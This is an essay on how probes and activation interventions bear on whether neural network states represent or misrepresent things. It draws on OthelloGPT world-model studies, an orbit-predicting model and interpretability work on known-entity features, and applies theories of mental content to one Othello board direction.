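Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network and change any of them, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. This lets them check whether a state carries particular information and whether the rest of the network uses it. It is harder to test whether the state is *supposed* to carry that information. Some of the most detailed experiments concern a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. One direction measured in its activations is a good test case for the theories.

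### What probes and interventions measure

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, without changing the network. To find out whether the activations carry information about parts of speech, researchers might collect the activations for thousands of words, label each word as a noun or a verb, train the probe on most of this data and test it on the rest.

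Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains how a probe measures information. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once we know h. A probe's expected loss is never lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss shows that the activations carry information. Suppose half the words are nouns and half are verbs, which makes H(Z) one bit. If a probe always gives one answer a probability of 99 per cent, and is right 99 per cent of the time, its loss is about 0.08 bits. The activations then carry at least 0.92 bits about the part of speech.

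*Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that it is easy to conclude too much from a successful probe. A powerful probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the network's activations, so researchers compare the trained network with an untrained one and prefer linear probes, which only compute weighted sums. A probe may also detect accidental correlations between activations and the property a researcher is looking for. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for such correlations. And a network may never use the information that a probe finds, which may be only a by-product of training.

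In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations and observe the effect on the output. Of the three criteria for representation mentioned at the start, a successful probe is enough for the first, information, and Harding uses interventions to test the other two. To test use, the researcher removes only the information about Z and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For instance, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If it used information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both figures closer to 50 per cent. A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the researcher had disturbed something else.

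The third criterion is misrepresentation. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. She can test this by moving the activations towards the pattern for a noun. If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, Harding counts the original activations as having misrepresented the word.

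Researchers have difficulty changing the information about one property without affecting the rest, because the same activations carry information about many properties. They can check some of the others with further probes, but not all of them. They also do not know exactly how later layers read the information, so Harding requires a change to work for every plausible probe. In practice, this means trying several.

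These tests also depend on a standard for what counts as a better output, which in Harding's framework comes from the researcher's description of the task. If a researcher described the task as rejecting grammatical sentences, correcting "waltzes" would make the output worse, and the test would no longer detect a misrepresentation. So the test can show that a state is wrong relative to a task, but someone who thinks representation requires a function still has to show that the network is supposed to perform that task.

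*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, none of which mentions error. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman requires robust behaviour rather than success because someone who systematically misreads a map of Toronto reliably gets lost but still has a map of Toronto. However, the map's makers had already settled which city it was of. For a network's state, we need some other reason to say that it is about one thing and the network uses it badly, rather than that it is about something else.

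### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are full, but finding the current colour of each disc requires tracking these changes.

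In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model to predict the next move in Othello. They used 20 million lists of moves, which a program had generated by choosing random legal moves. The model treated each playable square as a word, and nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. It could hardly have done this by memorising games, because a second network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

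The researchers then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. After the seventh layer, the probes had these error rates:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| Nonlinear | 26.2% | 1.7% |

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could in principle recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules and work out the board on its own. But an untrained network's activations also depend on the moves, and the nonlinear probe did badly on those. Training evidently made the board much easier to recover from the activations.

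To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then counted as errors the illegal moves that the network predicted and the legal moves that it missed, judged by the altered board. In 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive, because the network could not have learned the legal moves on those boards from examples.

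A single edit was not enough, because the disc often went back to its original colour in the next layer. The researchers had to repeat the edit in each later layer. Later layers still had access to unedited activations from earlier moves, so they could compute the original colour again. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network noticed a mistake.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board if its labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, the best accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

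We can see why the labels matter by letting m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and letting p be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers:

| m | p | m × p | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

No weighted sum of m and p, with or without a constant, is positive in the first and last rows and negative in the other two. A linear probe can therefore read m but not the colour, while a nonlinear probe can get the colour by combining m with p. So the suspicion that a probe might compute something itself was partly justified. The network had computed who owned each disc relative to the player, and the nonlinear probe had probably computed the colour from that.

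The linear probe also gives a direction in activation space for each square and label. Adding a multiple of the direction for "C4 is mine" to the activations should make the network treat C4 as belonging to the current player. Such additions worked about as well as the earlier edits, reducing the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Making an occupied square count as empty worked even better, with 0.02 errors.

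Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer of the network than the complete board did. Late in a game there are few empty squares, and most of them may be legal, so a simpler method might be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board changed its predictions even in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and to use the board even when it could do without it.

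Later studies extended the main result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy on a test that does not rely on labelled examples. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of two games, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear. They could use directions found for one game to edit the networks' representation of the board in the other, almost as well as with directions found for that other game.

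In another of their experiments, both games had the same rules, but one used a scrambled vocabulary, so the word for C4 in one game named a different square in the other. After the researchers rotated one set of directions to line up with the other, their average similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. This suggests that how the network encodes the board does not depend on particular words, but it does not show that the activations are about anything outside the game.

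Researchers disagree more about how the network gets from moves to predictions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as supporting a two-step account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But in 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues described the network as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules for special cases. These descriptions are compatible, because a special-case rule can help to maintain a representation that matches the board. For example, Lin's group found a neuron that responds to a capturing move by changing the represented owner of the trapped discs.

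The original result also depends on the games used in training. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues about a network trained on real championship games. The network sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, it produced mostly invalid games. Li and colleagues had already found that their own network trained on championship games predicted illegal moves about 5 per cent of the time, and that its board was harder to read, with a probe error of at least 9.4 per cent. That network had trained on about 112,000 games instead of 20 million.

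Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can distinguish legal from illegal moves using the activations of the network trained on random games. They leave open whether this information affects what the network does, and no effect is yet known. If later layers used it, the network would come closer to detecting its own mistakes, as Bickhard requires.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict accurately without learning the laws that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of the positions of its planets and sun. The model's predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The simulator used Newton's laws, so one might expect the model's states to reflect the masses, relative positions and velocities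 that determine an orbit.

To check, the researchers trained the model further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor. They then gave it more examples and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's formula makes the force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas depended only on the mass of a single body. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

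The researchers applied a related test to Othello, in which two different boards can allow the same moves. Models trained to report the whole board often reported a wrong one that allowed the right moves. When learning other new tasks, the models also tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves.

These results are compatible with the earlier experiments because they concern what a model learns from further training, and a network might use a state for its original task but not for a new one. But the results count against assuming that accurate prediction requires states that match the underlying facts. Orbits follow simple laws, so this is a limited domain where Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from efficiency should be most likely to hold. The model apparently found some other way to predict positions, and nothing in its original training penalised it for ignoring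 forces. A theory that bases content on what explained past success gives no reason to say that the model represented forces just because someone who knew about them could have made the same predictions.

### Features that fire for the wrong name

Language models sometimes invent facts, and researchers have begun to trace the activations responsible. They often train a second network to rebuild a model's activations from a few items in a large dictionary of directions, called features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a method of this kind to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer questions about people it has no information about. "Known entity" features, which respond to familiar names, suppress this refusal.

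When the researchers activated these features for a fictional person called Michael Batkin and suppressed the refusal, the model made up an answer. Similar errors occur without this intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the paper that introduced AlexNet, which Karpathy did not write. Apparently the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

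One could say that the feature misrepresented Karpathy as someone whose work the model could answer questions about, because it seems to be more than an unwelcome cause of a false answer. Harding's test would be to turn the feature down and see whether the model then declines to answer. That improvement alone would not show misrepresentation, since removing a brain tumour can also improve someone's behaviour. But unlike a tumour, the feature normally distinguishes names the model can answer questions about from names it cannot, and the mechanism for refusing depends on this difference.

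The feature could still plausibly represent either *I can answer this*, in which case it was wrong about Karpathy, or *this name is familiar*, in which case it was right and the mistake was to rely on familiarity. This resembles the dispute over whether a frog represents food or something small, dark and moving. Researchers could find out what triggers the feature by training a model on invented people, some mentioned often but with few facts, and others mentioned rarely but with detailed biographies. If the feature responded to the frequent names, Neander's approach would favour familiarity as the content. Millikan could reply that suppressing refusals helped only when the model had an answer.

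The feature's history complicates this further. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found similar directions in a model before it was trained as a chatbot. The same directions affected refusals in the chatbot version, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. The directions also interfere with the parts of the model that retrieve facts about a person or thing. If learning can create functions, the feature may first have helped control retrieval and only later acquired the function of controlling refusals. It could then have a different content for each of its consumers, as Collier thinks a toad's T5.2 cells have two contents.

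*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability research, raises the disjunction problem for a feature that responds to horses but also fires at a cow at night. It suggests deciding whether this is an error by looking at what training optimised the feature to do. One commenter replied that an activation is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, such as expecting to see a horse when someone switches on a light. The commenter's view is close to Piccinini's 2022 account of error, and it works for the "known entity" feature if we treat that feature as predicting that the model can recall an answer.

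*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 features of a small model for one that activates whenever the model is making something up. It found a feature closely tied to refusals but none that marked wrong answers in general. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topic, phrasing or format. We should expect this if a false representation is usually the same kind of state as a true one, with no extra feature marking it as false.

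### Six accounts of one direction

We can apply the main theories to a single measured state. Let M be the state of the Othello network when its activations are high along the direction for "C4 is mine". Probes show that M carries information about who owns C4, and edits show that the network uses that information. Suppose M occurs when the opponent owns C4, causing the network to predict an illegal move.

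| Account | Does M have a function? | What does M represent? | When is M wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | A derived one, if the training method had one to pass on | C4 is mine | C4 is not mine |
| Neander | No, unless we count training as selection | The moves so far make C4 mine | The moves so far do not make C4 mine |
| Shea | Yes, as part of how the network learned to predict legal moves | C4 is mine | C4 is not mine |
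| Piccinini | Only through its contribution to people's goals | C4 is mine, with derived content | C4 is not mine, or another available state would predict better |
| Deployment | Only if it helps with what people use the network for | Depends on the use | It fails to carry the information that the use requires |
| Causal role (Cummins, Hacohen) | Yes, relative to an explanation that cites it | Whatever the explanation says M tracks | It does not track this |

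On Millikan's theory, the early layers are the producer and the later layers are the consumer. The later layers predicted legal moves because M usually matched the owner of C4, so this match determines M's content. For a model trained on ordinary text, the simplest explanation of its success involved only words. In Othello, the simplest way to specify which moves can come next is to refer to the board, so Millikan has a better reason to choose the board here.

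Neander's strict definition gives M no function, because no ancestors passed it on. Suppose we extended her theory to training. M is caused by the moves on the list, not by the present board, although in a real game the same moves put the discs where they are. Her causal requirement would therefore give M the function of responding to a feature of the list, namely that its moves leave one of the current player's discs on C4. This resembles Ganson's objection about distance, where what vision seems to represent is not what causes the perception.

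The network trained on random games meets Shea's conditions for a task function fairly well, since it learned from feedback and can continue games unlike any in its training. The championship network is a weaker case, because small changes in the moves often made it fail.

On Piccinini's account, the network is an artifact with no goals of its own, so M can have a function only by helping people, and its content derives from theirs. On his 2022 account of error, M is wrong if the network had a better state available. Researchers can test this by replacing M with the state for "C4 is yours" and checking whether the predictions improve. This is almost the same as Harding's test for misrepresentation.

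On the deployment account, M's function depends on how people use the network. If someone uses the network to suggest legal moves, M has the function of indicating who owns C4. But Li and colleagues built the network to study it, and researchers may be more interested in its mistakes than in its legal moves. An M that occurs at the wrong time and reveals how the network works would then serve their purpose. A defender of the account could reply that they are studying a capacity for predicting legal moves, so this capacity still sets the standard.

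On Hacohen's account, M represents the owner of C4 relative to the two-step explanation, which relies on M tracking the owner. If a better explanation of late positions relied on a shortcut that did not involve the board, M would represent nothing relative to that explanation. Edits still work late in the game, which is a reason to think that M belongs in the explanation of late positions too.

### What further experiments could settle

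Some of these disagreements are empirical. To see whether M tracks the owner of C4 or only the set of legal moves, researchers could compare boards that allow the same moves but differ at C4. If M were the same for both boards, *C4 is mine* would be too specific a description of what M represents. As with the state for Canberra, researchers could also damage M during training and see whether further training restored it. Failure to restore M would weaken the claim that it persists because of what it does, a claim that matters for Shea but not for Hacohen.

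Other disagreements would remain. Suppose a player in a championship game forgets to turn over the disc on C4 and nobody notices. According to the list of moves, C4 is the player's, but the disc on the table is still the opponent's. If a network receives the list and M occurs, M is false if it represents the disc on the table and true if it represents a feature of the list. Everyone can agree on M's causes and effects, so a probe or an edit will not show which of these M represents.

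A network's history raises a similar difficulty. If a network's random weights happened to match those of the trained Othello network exactly, a coincidence like Swampman's, probes and edits would give the same results for both. But in the untrained network, M would have no function from training, so it would not yet have any content on Shea's theory. Nor would it have any on Millikan's, unless it derived a function from some other mechanism. On Hacohen's account, M would represent the owner of C4 just as it does in the trained network. On the deployment account, it would do so as soon as someone used the network to suggest moves.
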